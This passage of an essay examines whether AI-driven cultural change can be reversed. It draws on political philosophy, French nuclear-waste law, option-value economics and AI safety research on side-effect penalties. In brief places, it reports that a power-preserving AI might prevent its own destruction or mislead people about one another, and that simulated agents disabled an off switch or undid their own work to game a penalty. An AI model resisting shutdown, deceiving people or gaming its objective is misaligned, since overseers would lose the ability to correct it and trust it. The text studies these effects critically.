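Will Kymlicka extended this reasoning to cultures. People mostly choose among the ways of life that their language and upbringing have taught them to understand, so he argued that they need a secure culture in order to choose. In *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989), he separated a culture's character, meaning its present norms, values and institutions, from its structure, which gives its members a context of choice. During the Quiet Revolution, French-speaking Quebecers greatly changed the character of their culture, but they could still choose how to live from a range of options in French. Kymlicka thought liberals should protect the structure and leave people free to change the character.

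*Culture and the Abstract Individual* (Bogoros 1994) argues that this distinction fails. One difficulty is that the options consist of norms and institutions. If every monastery in a country closes, the character of its culture changes and its people lose the option of a monastic life. Someone has to judge how many options, and which ones, a culture can lose before it stops being an adequate context of choice.

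Kymlicka also wrote in 1995 that people should be able to examine their beliefs using whatever "information, examples, and arguments our culture can provide". *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* points out that this demand is weaker than Rawls's, and argues that people can fully evaluate their values only if they can compare them with other values. The difference would matter a great deal if AI systems curated a culture until it contained no arguments against itself. Its members could examine every belief using everything their culture provided and still never come across a reason to change.

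### What a population needs in order to change course

Kymlicka thought that individuals do not choose the range of options available to them. This is roughly true of one person, but over several generations a population makes its own range, by writing new songs, founding new churches and letting old ones close. Each resident of a country might choose freely among thousands of AI-made songs, while no group of residents could influence which songs were available. Individual freedom of choice is therefore not enough for a population to retain agency over its culture.

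Suppose AI systems have written nearly all the children's stories in a town for many years, and parents there want people to write them again. The parents have to know that stories were once different, or at least that they could be. Somebody has to be able to write a good story and teach others to do it. Parents who dislike the stories also need a newspaper, school board or association through which their objections can lead to a decision. Finally, the new stories have to reach children, which will be difficult if a recommendation system ranks them below everything else.

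In general, a population needs knowledge of alternatives, the skills to make and pass on culture, institutions for dissent, and influence over what spreads. Kulveit and colleagues list several ways people now deliberately guide culture, including education, critical discourse, and content production and moderation, all of which draw on these abilities. A population can make up for some losses. If nobody can write stories any more but the school board works well, the board can pay people to learn from old books. A lack of knowledge of alternatives is much harder to make up for, because people who have never heard of an alternative have no reason to ask the school board for it.

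Opting out may also become harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as AI systems mediate more of culture, people who avoid them will lose more contact with other people. Some parts of culture might eventually become inaccessible without AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. But people who need lawyers still have influence over the law, since they can instruct a lawyer, hire a different one, and vote for legislators who promise to change the rules. Depending on AI systems would threaten people's agency mainly if they had no similar options.

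### Flourishing and marginal at once

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute cultural disempowerment. In the relative case, human culture flourishes, perhaps more than ever, but becomes marginal. Their example is the culture of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional art, digital media have spread cultural knowledge more widely, and different peoples have stronger connections with one another. Yet their cultures have relatively little influence within the states where they live. A community may run excellent language classes and still have little say over the broadcasters, employers and national laws that affect whether its children keep speaking the language.

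The comparison has limits. Indigenous peoples became marginal largely because states took their land and broke up their communities, not because a rival produced art more cheaply. The majority culture around them also consists of people, whom they can persuade, vote against or take to court. Kulveit and colleagues offer the case as an illustration, and we cannot infer from it how likely AI systems are to marginalise everybody else. But it does show that lively cultural production is poor evidence of influence.

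Suppose people in a country release 10,000 songs a year. With the help of AI tools they later release 20,000, while AI systems release another 980,000 on their own. Human output has doubled, but its share has fallen from 100 percent to 2 percent. If listeners can easily find human songs and pass them on, people may be as able as before to start a new musical fashion. They will be much less able to do so if AI systems choose most of what listeners hear and musicians have to write songs that suit those systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like the second case, and compare it with the way people already tailor their work to social media algorithms.

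They concede that relative disempowerment is not obviously bad in itself, but worry that harmful cultural drift could speed up because people would be less able to steer it. A defender of retained agency has to decide how much influence is enough, and whether to measure it against what people used to have or what AI systems have now.

Absolute disempowerment can take two forms. People might become irrelevant to a culture that changes too fast for them to understand or enjoy. Or AI systems might draw people into ideological conflicts they barely understand, or manipulate them so reliably that their own judgment makes little difference. Both would fail the test. Most people already cannot follow some parts of their culture, such as modern mathematics, and lose little agency as a result. The loss would be serious if they could no longer understand the rules, values and relationships they live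 by.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

If regulators or engineers are to protect agency, it would help to be able to measure it. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham propose a measure that an AI system could use when choosing its actions. It is based on the number of goals a person could reach, whatever goals the person actually has. For each possible goal *g*, the AI system estimates the probability *V*(*g*) that the person would reach it if they tried, allowing for mistakes, limited knowledge and other people's behaviour. With the setting Heitzig and Potham prefer, the person's power in bits is:

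*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)²

Someone who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has log₂ 2, or 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, can reach each outcome with a probability of only one half. The squared probabilities then add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, so this person has log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to what people can do reliably.

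This measure suits the idea of retained agency because it does not depend on what people want now. People would score higher if they became able to make, find or ban other songs, but not merely because an AI system persuaded everyone to love the songs it made.

Heitzig and Potham also wanted to stop an AI system from taking power from some people to give it to others. If *X* is a person's effective number of options, their formula adds up 1/*X* for everyone, and a lower total is better. Two people with two options each give ½ + ½ = 1. If one person drops to one option, the total is more than 1 however many options the other gains, so the AI system has no reason to make the trade.

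The protection is weaker in a larger group. Three people with two options each give a total of 1.5. If one loses their last choice and the other two go up to five options each, the total is 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4, which counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, state the general rule. A parameter ξ controls how strongly the formula protects the people with the least power, and it guarantees that gains to *k* others who also start with two options cannot make up for the loss of one person's last choice if

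*k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1

The calculations above use ξ = 1, which protects a person against gains to only one other person. To protect a lone dissenter against gains to a million others, a designer would need to set ξ to about 20. The choice of ξ could determine whether a small linguistic minority keeps its broadcasts when most of the country would gain a little from closing them.

The practical evidence so far comes from a very small simulation in the 2025 paper. A robot and a person shared a grid, and a locked door separated the person from the square they wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, because this gave the person access to more squares. The 2026 paper adds mathematical arguments and more simple examples, but no new experiment.

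Applying the measure to culture would be much harder. People change a culture mainly by influencing one another, and Heitzig and Potham say they have not yet studied people's ability to influence other people's power. A resident who wants human musicians to lead the town's festivals can hardly achieve this alone. The measure might therefore give every resident a very low chance of reaching that goal, even if they could easily reach it together. The 2026 paper suggests in a footnote that one could also define power for groups.

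Heitzig and Potham also warn that an AI system might rely on a convenient but inaccurate model of how people behave. It might even mislead people about one another, if false beliefs helped them coordinate and so increased their measured power. It could then raise a population's measured power while damaging people's knowledge of their own culture. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the system for giving people false beliefs about how others behave, and call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

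### Nuclear waste and living heritage

Two institutions define their aims partly by what people will be able to do. One is a French law on radioactive waste. France plans to bury its most dangerous long-lived waste deep underground, and the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi précisant les modalités de création d'une installation de stockage* (2016) requires the repository to be reversible. It defines reversibility as the capacity of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository or to reassess earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. This definition doesn't require anyone to return the rock to its earlier state.

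To put this into practice, the law requires the operator to build in stages, keep the design adaptable and keep waste packages retrievable for a period that fits the plans for closure. Reviews must take place at least every five years. The repository must stay reversible for at least 100 years, and only a new law can authorise its final closure.

In *Amendement no 6*, the deputies Carvalho, Asensi and colleagues (2016) called the definition unsatisfactory and proposed adding the possibility of going back on the previous generation's decisions, but the amendment was withdrawn. In a written answer on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the government said the definition already preserved future generations' capacity to go back on choices. The two sides disagreed, in effect, about whether it is enough to be able to reconsider a decision without being able to undo it.

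Environmental groups later complained that the law did not guarantee reversibility beyond 100 years, after which damage to water supplies might limit what later generations could do. In *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023* (2023), France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, held that when lawmakers adopt measures that could cause serious and lasting environmental harm, they must preserve later generations' freedom to choose how to meet their own needs. It nevertheless upheld the law because of its safeguards. Keeping a repository open preserves a choice but requires people to keep guarding it, and the court noted that lawmakers had not wanted to leave the whole burden of managing the waste to future generations.

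UNESCO's 2003 convention on intangible cultural heritage covers practices such as rituals, crafts and performances. It describes this heritage as constantly recreated by communities, and defines safeguarding as making sure it remains viable. UNESCO's earlier approach, set out in a 1989 recommendation, had concentrated on documenting and archiving folklore and protecting researchers' interests, according to Smeets (2025), a former secretary of the convention, in *Definitions and Glossaries for UNESCO’s 2003 Convention*. Participants in a 1999 conference criticised the recommendation and stressed the agency of the people to whom the traditions belonged. The Dutch Centre for Intangible Cultural Heritage's *What is meant by ‘safeguarding’ intangible cultural heritage?* also says that safeguarding does not mean keeping a practice as it used to be, and that the practitioners do the safeguarding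 themselves.

Archives can help people revive a practice, as old texts did with Hebrew, but a recording of a dance does not give anyone the ability to change the dance and teach the new version. Viability is not quite the same as retained agency either. A community that decides to let a practice die out because it prefers to do other things still has its agency, even though the practice is no longer viable.

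### A lost lament and an unused vote

Reversibility and retained agency can give opposite answers about the same change. In one invented case, a fishing town has a traditional lament that women sing at funerals. Younger residents dislike it, and after years of argument the town gives it up. Nobody records the last singer before she dies, so nobody can ever restore the lament. But the residents run their own schools and choir, know how other towns conduct funerals, and have already invented a new ceremony and changed it twice.

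The town's loss is permanent, but its residents can still shape their culture about as well as before. A defender of retained agency would therefore see little reason for a regulator to intervene. This seems right if one cares about the residents' options in general, but for a granddaughter who longs to hear that particular lament, the loss is irreparable in Sunstein's sense.

In the second case, a country lets an AI system choose nearly all the news, songs and stories its residents see and hear. Any town can switch to human editors with a single council vote. The old archives are intact, trained editors are available from abroad, and the switch would cost almost nothing. After thirty years, no council has held the vote. The AI system seldom shows anyone criticism of its choices, few residents have seen a different selection, and councillors rely on the same system to learn what the public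 wants.

The change here is technically easy to undo, but the residents may have lost much of their ability to decide to undo it. They may also be content with it. Some might have studied the alternatives and concluded that the AI system does a better job, in which case keeping it is a use of their agency. Others might never have thought about it. Both groups behave the same way, so a regulator could not tell them apart by counting votes. The regulator could learn more by letting a few towns use human editors for a year and then asking their residents to choose.

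Heitzig and Potham's measure might miss the problem, because it estimates what people could achieve if they had a certain goal. The residents' score could be high because they would easily win the vote if they wanted to, even though hardly any of them would ever come to want to. Retained agency therefore has to include a realistic chance of forming new goals. This requirement brings back some of the difficulty with endorsement, because judging whether people are unwilling or merely unaware means asking what they would think if they knew more.

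### When people lose agency for good

The two cases support the critic's claim that agency can matter more than whether a particular change is reversible. But they don't show that a regulator can ignore reversibility, because people can lose agency temporarily or permanently.

Two hypothetical governments censor all criticism of the national culture. One falls after five years, while most of the country's writers and teachers are still alive, and the newspapers reopen within months. The other lasts eighty years and destroys the libraries, so by the end nobody remembers how people used to argue in public. In the third year, the two populations might have equally little agency. Anyone who could prevent only one of these regimes would want to know which loss people could recover from.

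A critic who tried to avoid this judgment by forbidding any loss of agency would rule out losses that people accept because they expect them to end, such as limits on public gatherings during an epidemic. People also often give up old skills. Few can now recite a long epic from memory, and a population that lost this skill lost one way of making and passing on culture. If "irreversible" meant that a population's abilities never again became exactly what they were, every loss of agency would be irreversible too, and the critic's original argument would count against the critic's own test. The defender of retained agency therefore has to ask whether people could recover the abilities that matter, and how difficult that would be.

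The same question comes up when people use their agency to give it away. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person should not be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up all his later freedom. Similarly, someone who values agency can respect a population's vote to hand its culture over to AI systems for a year but object to a vote to do so forever. The only basis for treating them differently is that people could not reverse the second vote.

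Heitzig and Potham's measure leads to similar distinctions. In their examples, an AI system that protects human power sometimes asks for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible command, because afterwards the person could no longer change their mind. It also usually lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it, since they would permanently lose its help. The second result is uncomfortable, because people might have good reasons to get rid of an AI system permanently. Whether the system prevents its destruction depends on its own estimate of how much it empowers them.

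The critic can fairly reply that this is no longer the reversibility test they objected to. A regulator who protects agency can ignore the lost lament and concentrate on schools, editors and the ability to dissent, which rules out many false alarms. But the regulator still has to judge whether a loss of agency can be reversed.

Agency is also harder to observe than a song or a language, because people may not discover that they have lost an ability until they try to use it. The French law deals with this by requiring a pilot phase in which the operator practises retrieving waste packages. A country that relied on AI tutors could similarly have human teachers run a few schools without the AI each year, to find out whether they still can.

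## Degrees of reversibility and their link to risk

Each of the critic's replacement tests led back to reversibility, so a defender of the reversibility test can return to its weaker version, in which harmful changes deserve more caution the harder they would be to undo. This reply works only if people can compare, at least roughly, how hard different changes would be to undo, and if the difference affects how they should act.

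### Cost, time and hysteresis

Undoing a change can take more time and effort, and cause more loss, the longer people wait. If a country replaced its school music teachers with AI tutors and wanted the teachers back two years later, it could rehire most of them. After thirty years, most would have retired, and the country might first have to find people who could train new ones. Bringing teachers back would be harder even if the tutors hadn't changed at all. Time also matters separately from money. If two restorations cost the same but one takes two years and the other takes forty, many of the people who wanted the slower one will die before it is complete.

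Some changes are harder to undo than to make, a pattern scientists call hysteresis. An iron bar can stay magnetised after the magnetising current stops, and demagnetising it may take a current in the opposite direction.

Something similar can happen when people want to do what their neighbours do. Suppose everyone in a town reads the same newspaper, and each reader gains 3 points from being able to discuss it with the others. An AI news feed is otherwise just as good. A company offers the feed at a discount worth 4 points, and everyone switches. When the discount ends, nobody goes back, because anyone who did so alone would lose 3 points. To bring readers back one by one, the newspaper would have to offer a discount worth more than 3 points. If its best reporters had left in the meantime, making the paper 2 points worse, the discount would have to be worth more than 5.

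The readers could also agree to return on the same day. If the newspaper were still as good as before, nobody would lose anything by returning. How hard it is to undo a change therefore depends partly on whether people can act together.

Reversibility can also depend on psychology. Sunstein discusses a 1989 American court case about a law that requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before going ahead. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, argued that committing to a project before the study creates a risk, because officials are reluctant to tear down what they have already built. A later study may therefore have little effect on what they do, even if it shows that the project is harmful. A school system that had spent years installing AI tutors might be just as reluctant to remove them.

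### Counting what a change puts out of reach

AI researchers have tried to turn degrees of reversibility into numbers, though for another purpose. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to stop AI systems from doing unnecessary damage while carrying out a task. A robot that has to carry a box across a room, for example, should not break a vase on the way. Programmers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so the researchers looked for a general penalty to subtract from its reward:

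reward for the task − β × penalty

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. A complete ban on irreversible acts would be too strict, because the robot could never break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable penalty, the robot walks around the vase, because the detour takes little time, but still breaks the eggs, because the omelette earns a large reward.

One possible penalty depends on whether the robot could still get back to a baseline state *b*, such as the state in which it started. Let *R*(*s*; *b*) be the reachability of *b* from the current state *s*. If time doesn't matter, this is the highest probability with which the robot could ever get from *s* to *b*. The penalty is then:

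1 − *R*(*s*; *b*)

After any irreversible act, *R* is 0 and the penalty is 1. A robot that has broken one vase therefore pays nothing extra for breaking another ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, takes every possible state into account. It is the average, over all states *x*, of

max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

For each state, this is how much harder the state has become to reach, or zero if it has become easier.

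Suppose a town can at first hold its funerals in any of ten ways. Change A rules out only the original way. Change B rules out every way except the new one.

| | Ways still open | Penalty for losing the starting state | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Change B | 1 of 10 | 1 | 0.9 |

A strict test of return treats the two changes alike, although B costs the town nine times as many of its options.

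The measure can also account for time. If each year of delay multiplies reachability by 0.9, a state that people could certainly restore in five years has a reachability of about 0.59, one that would take twenty years has about 0.12, and one they could never restore has 0. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this still leaves out the other resources needed, since a state may be only one step away but take a great deal of money or effort to reach.

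In one test, a simulated agent moved through a small grid where a box blocked the way to the goal. The quickest route pushed the box permanently into a corner. A slightly longer route pushed it to the right, and the agent could push it back later, but would then be standing on the other side of it. Neither route allowed an exact return to the starting state. Agents that lost reward for making the starting state unreachable pushed the box into the corner, as did agents without any penalty. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route.

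The researchers tried several values of β for each penalty and used the one that worked best. The simpler penalty therefore failed even with the best β they tried. The success of relative reachability is weaker evidence, because its β was chosen the same way and the grids were tiny.

Relative reachability also differs from counting options. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that destroys a plate of sushi and puts a vase in its place. The number of options might stay the same, but relative reachability would fall for every state that contained the sushi, and the agent would receive a penalty. Similarly, when the fishing town lost its funeral lament and invented a new ceremony, its number of options might not have changed, but relative reachability would reflect the loss of the lament.

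A penalty that counts only lost options would treat a change that closed one option and opened a hundred as a loss, which some people would see as a fault. Ignoring gains can also be risky. In another simulation, agents could disable an off switch that would otherwise have stopped them before they reached their goal. When the baseline was a world in which the agent did nothing, agents penalised only for losing options disabled the switch, while those also penalised for gaining options left it alone. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes.

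### Which states count

To apply relative reachability to a culture, someone has to decide which states to count. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value more, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. The weights can determine the result. If a mourner cares only about the original funeral, and the original state gets all the weight, changes A and B both score 1 again. If every way of holding a funeral matters equally, B is nine times worse than A.

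Relative reachability also depends on how finely a regulator describes the states. If two states count as the same only when people remember the same past, no state occurs twice. After any change, every future in which the change never happened is out of reach, so replacing a brand of pen closes off as many futures as abolishing the schools. The critic's premise would then make relative reachability as uninformative as the strict test. To avoid this, a regulator has to group states by the features people care about, such as whether children can learn to sing the lament, and ignore whether anyone remembers a time when they couldn't.

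The baseline matters too. In one of the simulations, a conveyor belt carried a sushi dish to a hungry customer, who would eat it, an irreversible change. Agents that used relative reachability and compared the world with its starting state took the dish off the belt, so the customer did not get to eat it. A regulator who compared a culture with its condition on a fixed date would similarly have a reason to obstruct changes that people were making for themselves.

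In this simulation, agents with the simpler penalty left the dish alone. The starting state became unreachable whatever they did, so they always received the maximum penalty, and it had no effect on their choices. The critic's argument about a test that every change fails was right in this case.

The obvious remedy is to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The customer eats in both cases, so the meal no longer counts against the agent. But this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. When the researchers rewarded agents for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, some collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken if they had never acted. If an AI system with this penalty helped a community save its dialect, it might then have a reason to let the dialect die.

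Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, and include the later effects of both. This worked in their simulations, but the penalty depends on what would happen by default. If a robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the robot receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, an AI system might not be penalized for damaging a dialect that was about to die out anyway.

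The researchers' program could also calculate exactly what would have happened if an agent had done nothing. Nobody can rerun a country's history to see what would have happened without AI, although researchers sometimes find a rough substitute, such as comparing East Germans with West Germans. Even in a simulation, calculating reachability between every pair of states becomes impractical in environments much more complex than a small grid. A regulator could not give a culture an exact score, but could still judge that a change resembled B more than A.

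### Why the cost of undoing affects the decision

Economists have shown that how reversible a decision is can affect what people should do. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, studied decisions that people can postpone until they know more. As Sunstein recounts, Arrow and Fisher imagined authorities deciding whether to keep a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. If they keep it, they can still log it later, but if they log it and then discover how valuable it was, they cannot get it back. It can therefore be worth giving up some benefit now to keep the choice open. Economists call the value of keeping it open "option value", or "quasi-option value" when they want to distinguish it from a related concept.

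The same reasoning applies to a country deciding whether to replace its music teachers with AI tutors. The tutors would add 10 points of benefit in the first period. After that, there is a 60 percent chance that they turn out well and add another 20 points, and a 40 percent chance that they turn out badly and subtract 40. If they turn out badly, the country can avoid the loss of 40 by bringing the teachers back, but doing so subtracts *c* points. If *c* is more than 40, the country does better to keep the tutors.

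The expected value of adopting the tutors now is:

10 + 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × min(40, *c*) = 22 − 0.4 × min(40, *c*)

If the country can learn by waiting whether the tutors would work out well, it gives up the first 10 points but adopts the tutors only if they would. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 points.

| Cost of undoing, *c* | Value of adopting now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
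| 0 | 22 | 12 | Adopt now |
| 10 | 18 | 12 | Adopt now |
| 25 | 12 | 12 | Equal |
| 30 | 10 | 12 | Wait |
| 40 or more | 6 | 12 | Wait |

In every row, the change is irreversible in the critic's sense, because the country would never again be one that had not tried AI tutors. Yet the best decision depends on how much it would cost to undo the change. The main reply to the critic's inference is therefore that the degree of reversibility can determine what people should do, even though no change is fully reversible.

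The example also shows how an official could overlook option value. If nobody could undo a bad result and the official compared only adopting the tutors now with never adopting them, adopting would look better, with an expected value of 6 against 0. That comparison leaves out waiting, which is worth 12. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines the option value as the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate choices, which here is 12 − 6 = 6.

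Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, presents a slightly different measure. It assumes that people hold off at first, and compares choosing after they have learned more with choosing on what they expect now:

E[max(adopt, don't adopt)] − max(E[adopt], E[don't adopt])

With perfect information, the country would get 12 on average. Without it, adopting the tutors later would be worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 = −4, so the country would never adopt them and would get 0. The information is worth 12 − 0 = 12. This difference can never be negative, because anyone who has the information can ignore it and make the choice they would have made without it.

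Economists have few estimates of how large option value is in practice, and the OECD chapter describes very different results. One study of tropical forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but that this mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, the implied value of having a year to learn more before committing was over 75 percent of what people would pay on average. We can't infer much about culture from either result, but they give no reason to assume that option value is always large.

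### Sunstein's precautionary principle

Sunstein uses option value to support his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When people face a loss that would be very costly or impossible to repair, and don't know how likely or how large it is, they should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open. He compares this to marriage, where couples have reason to do much more to keep their options open beforehand if divorce is difficult than if it is easy.

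How much extra they should pay depends on the size and probability of the harm as well as the cost of undoing it. In the example of the tutors, waiting is better only if

10 < 0.4 × min(40, *c*)

Waiting is worthwhile only if the benefit of adopting early is smaller than the expected loss from a bad result. The 20 points from a good result don't affect this comparison, because the country gets them whether or not it waits. If the chance of a bad result were 20 percent instead of 40, the expected loss could never be more than 8 points, so waiting would never be worthwhile, even if nobody could undo the change. Sunstein describes irreversibility as an "amplifier", meaning that it makes an existing harm count for more.

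Caution can mean acting now rather than waiting. Sunstein cites the judge Richard Posner, who argued that modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions could buy an option, because they would make it cheaper to slow global warming later. A country could likewise adopt AI tutors but keep enough music teachers in work to rebuild the profession. If this subtracted 3 points and reduced *c* from 40 to 15, adopting the tutors would be worth 22 − 3 − 6 = 13. That is slightly better than waiting, and more than twice as good as adopting them without this protection. A regulator who asks only whether a change is reversible could easily overlook this choice.

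### When waiting teaches nothing

Waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime, as Fisher stresses. If the only way to discover how AI tutors affect music is to use them, a country learns nothing by waiting. When nobody can undo a bad result, adopting the tutors later has an expected value of −4, so the country would never do it. Adopting them now has an expected value of 6. The country therefore has no reason to wait, even though the harm is as permanent as before.

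A trial can restore some of the advantage. If the country uses the tutors in a tenth of its schools and learns everything it needs to know, it gains 1 point at first. Adopting the tutors everywhere if they turn out well then adds an average of 12 points. The chance that they turn out badly in the trial schools subtracts an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The total is 11.4, almost as much as waiting would be worth if it taught the country everything.

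But small trials of cultural changes can mislead people. The first residents to try the AI news feed would lose the pleasure of discussing the newspaper with their neighbours, so the feed would seem worse than it would be if everyone used it. A trial could also make a change look better than it is, if participants relied on neighbours who had kept the old skills.

People also have to recognise a bad result when they see one. Suppose adopting the tutors changes tastes so much that the country would recognise a bad result only a quarter of the time. Even if bringing the teachers back were free, the other three quarters of bad results would remain. Adopting now would be worth

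22 − 0.4 × 0.75 × 40 = 10

which is less than the 12 points from waiting, provided that the country can learn without changing its tastes, for example by watching what happens abroad. Sahoo's claim that people may mistake a harmful drift for a change in their own tastes therefore affects how much caution is sensible. A change that people could easily undo may still deserve as much caution as an expensive one if they are unlikely to see any reason to undo it.

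The points in the example also reflect the country's standards before the change. If its citizens later approve of the results for good reasons, failing to bring the teachers back is not a mistake. Option value is easiest to calculate when people learn new facts but keep the same values, and cultural change often alters both what people know and what they value.

### Cases in which learning does not favour flexibility

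Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that expecting to learn more does not always mean people should commit themselves less. He compared situations in which people are equally uncertain now but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision.

When a choice is all-or-nothing, expecting to learn more later can't make the irreversible option more attractive, because only people who haven't yet taken it can use the new information. Epstein found something similar for a planner who can pave any share of a country's farmland but can't turn highways back into farms. If the planner expects to learn more about future needs, they should pave the same amount of land or less.

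A person who spends money today can't use it later, so spending is also irreversible. But Epstein found that people who expect to learn more don't always spend less. One explanation is that better information lets people use their savings better. This gives them a reason to save more, but it also makes them better off, so they may spend some of the gain now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* likewise finds that learning may not favour flexibility when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

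A firm may face a similar complication if it has to buy machines before it knows what price its product will fetch, but can hire workers afterwards. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain that expecting to learn the price can lead the firm to buy either fewer machines or more, depending partly on how easily workers can replace them. They argue that buying more isn't a true exception to the rule that learning favours flexibility, because having the fewest machines doesn't always give a firm the most flexibility. A larger factory, for instance, may make it easier to expand if the price turns out to be high. They conclude that learning favours flexibility much more widely than Epstein's results suggested. They accept that it doesn't in two cases, but consider these special and probably unimportant in practice.

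Even if they are right, regulators should be careful about applying the result to culture. People usually adopt a cultural change gradually, and what they enjoy later depends on what they did earlier, as when a child who learns music from an AI tutor grows up to prefer different songs. Economists have found it harder to establish general results for such choices. It can also be unclear which choice is more flexible. Teaching every child a foreign language uses time that schools could have spent on the local language, but gives them access to more ideas and places.

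The dispute is about how people should respond when they expect to learn more. It does not undermine the simpler claim that a harmful result is worse, or at least no better, when it is harder to undo. In the example of the tutors, raising *c* can never increase the value of adopting them.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

Caution can also cause permanent losses. Sunstein points out that cutting the use of fossil fuels could increase reliance on nuclear power, which carries its own irreversible risks. Some American courts used to presume that they should halt a project if an agency had not properly studied its environmental effects. They made an exception where halting the project would itself cause irreparable damage, for instance by blocking a logging road that workers needed to remove diseased trees before the infection spread.

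Delaying an AI system could do similar harm to a culture. If a language has only a few elderly speakers, a system that helps them record it and teach it to children may be useful only for the next few years. A government that waited ten years to study the system's effects might lose the language for good. In the earlier example, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the opportunity disappears during the delay. The value of waiting then falls from 12 to 8.4, and waiting is better only if the cost of undoing exceeds 34 instead of 25.

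The people harmed by waiting may be those least able to bear it. Sunstein notes that poor countries may have the most to gain from genetic engineering, even though some of its risks are irreversible. Delaying AI music tutors might hardly affect a school with a good teacher, but pupils at a school with no music teacher would go without lessons.

He also considers the argument that later generations will be richer and know more than we do, so we should leave more of the problems to them. This is more persuasive for some cultural losses than for others. A rich country could retrain its music teachers, but no amount of money could recover an unrecorded lament after its last singer had died. If we wait, later generations could have more resources but be too late to save some traditions.

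Option value also fails to capture Sunstein's other kind of irreversibility, the loss of things that have no equivalent in money. His example is a wild river, which people value partly for its origins and history and which an artificial watercourse could not replace. The −40 in the example of the tutors can represent how much people would give up to avoid a loss, but not what they would lose.

Unique things still have finite value. People spend limited amounts on seeing their friends and protecting their children, and a town may reasonably decide that it can't afford to preserve every song. Unique things may also be at stake on both sides of a decision. A government that kept AI translation out of a village to protect its traditional way of life might prevent friendships, or an exchange of songs with people abroad, that no later policy could replace.

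### Changes that should be hard to undo

Flexibility is not always desirable. Sunstein gives the example of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens when he heard them sing. Sunstein calls the benefit of limiting one's own later choices "precommitment value". A constitution can work the same way by preventing a temporary majority from changing certain rules.

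Many good cultural changes would be worse if people could easily undo them. Few people would want a country to be able to bring back slavery, or take the vote away from women, as easily as it could redesign its stamps. If regulators saw danger whenever a change became harder to undo, they would have to count the strength of the norm against slavery as a concern. The defender's reply avoids this because it applies only to *harmful* changes, but someone still has to judge which changes are harmful.

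People often have to make that judgment before they know the results. Sunstein warns that a precommitment can cause problems, including some that would justify a commitment in the opposite direction. A generation that made its official religion almost impossible to abolish might be as confident as one that did the same for freedom of the press. Protecting the press is easier to defend because people who inherit a free press can still use it to argue against the rule that protects it.

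## What has been measured of AI-driven cultural change

Chatbots have been in wide use since the end of 2022, and researchers have seen some of their effects on people spread and, in at least one case, fade. It is much less clear whether people can undo such effects on purpose, because few studies have taken the AI system away and examined what remained.

### A word that rose and fell

Early versions of ChatGPT used some English words, most conspicuously "delve", far more often than people do. When these words became more common in scientific writing, it was hard to tell whether scientists had picked them up or had pasted in ChatGPT's text. To rule out pasted text, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. Their study now covers podcasts up to April 2026. They used a classifier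 to select spontaneous conversations, leaving 824,634 episodes and 737,083 hours of talk.

To estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, the team combined words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids into a weighted average that had closely followed "delve" before the release. They then measured how far the use of "delve" diverged from that average afterwards.

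| Podcasts | "Delve" 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | "Delve" by the end of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44 percent above the estimate | 15 percent below |
| Education | 32 percent above | 11 percent below |
| Business | 31 percent above | 30 percent below |
| Sample from all categories | 9 percent above | 35 percent below |

The early rise was statistically clear in science and business, borderline in education, and weak in the general sample. Sports podcasters never adopted the word. The gap peaked around mid-2024 and then closed.

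Yakura and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall. "Delve" had become a well-known sign of AI-written text, so speakers may have started to avoid it. OpenAI also changed its models, and later versions used the word much less. Both happened at about the same time, so the podcast data don't show how much each contributed. If speakers dropped the word themselves, people can reverse a small cultural change with little effort and no coordination once they notice it. If the fall was mainly OpenAI's doing, the reversal depended on a decision by one company.

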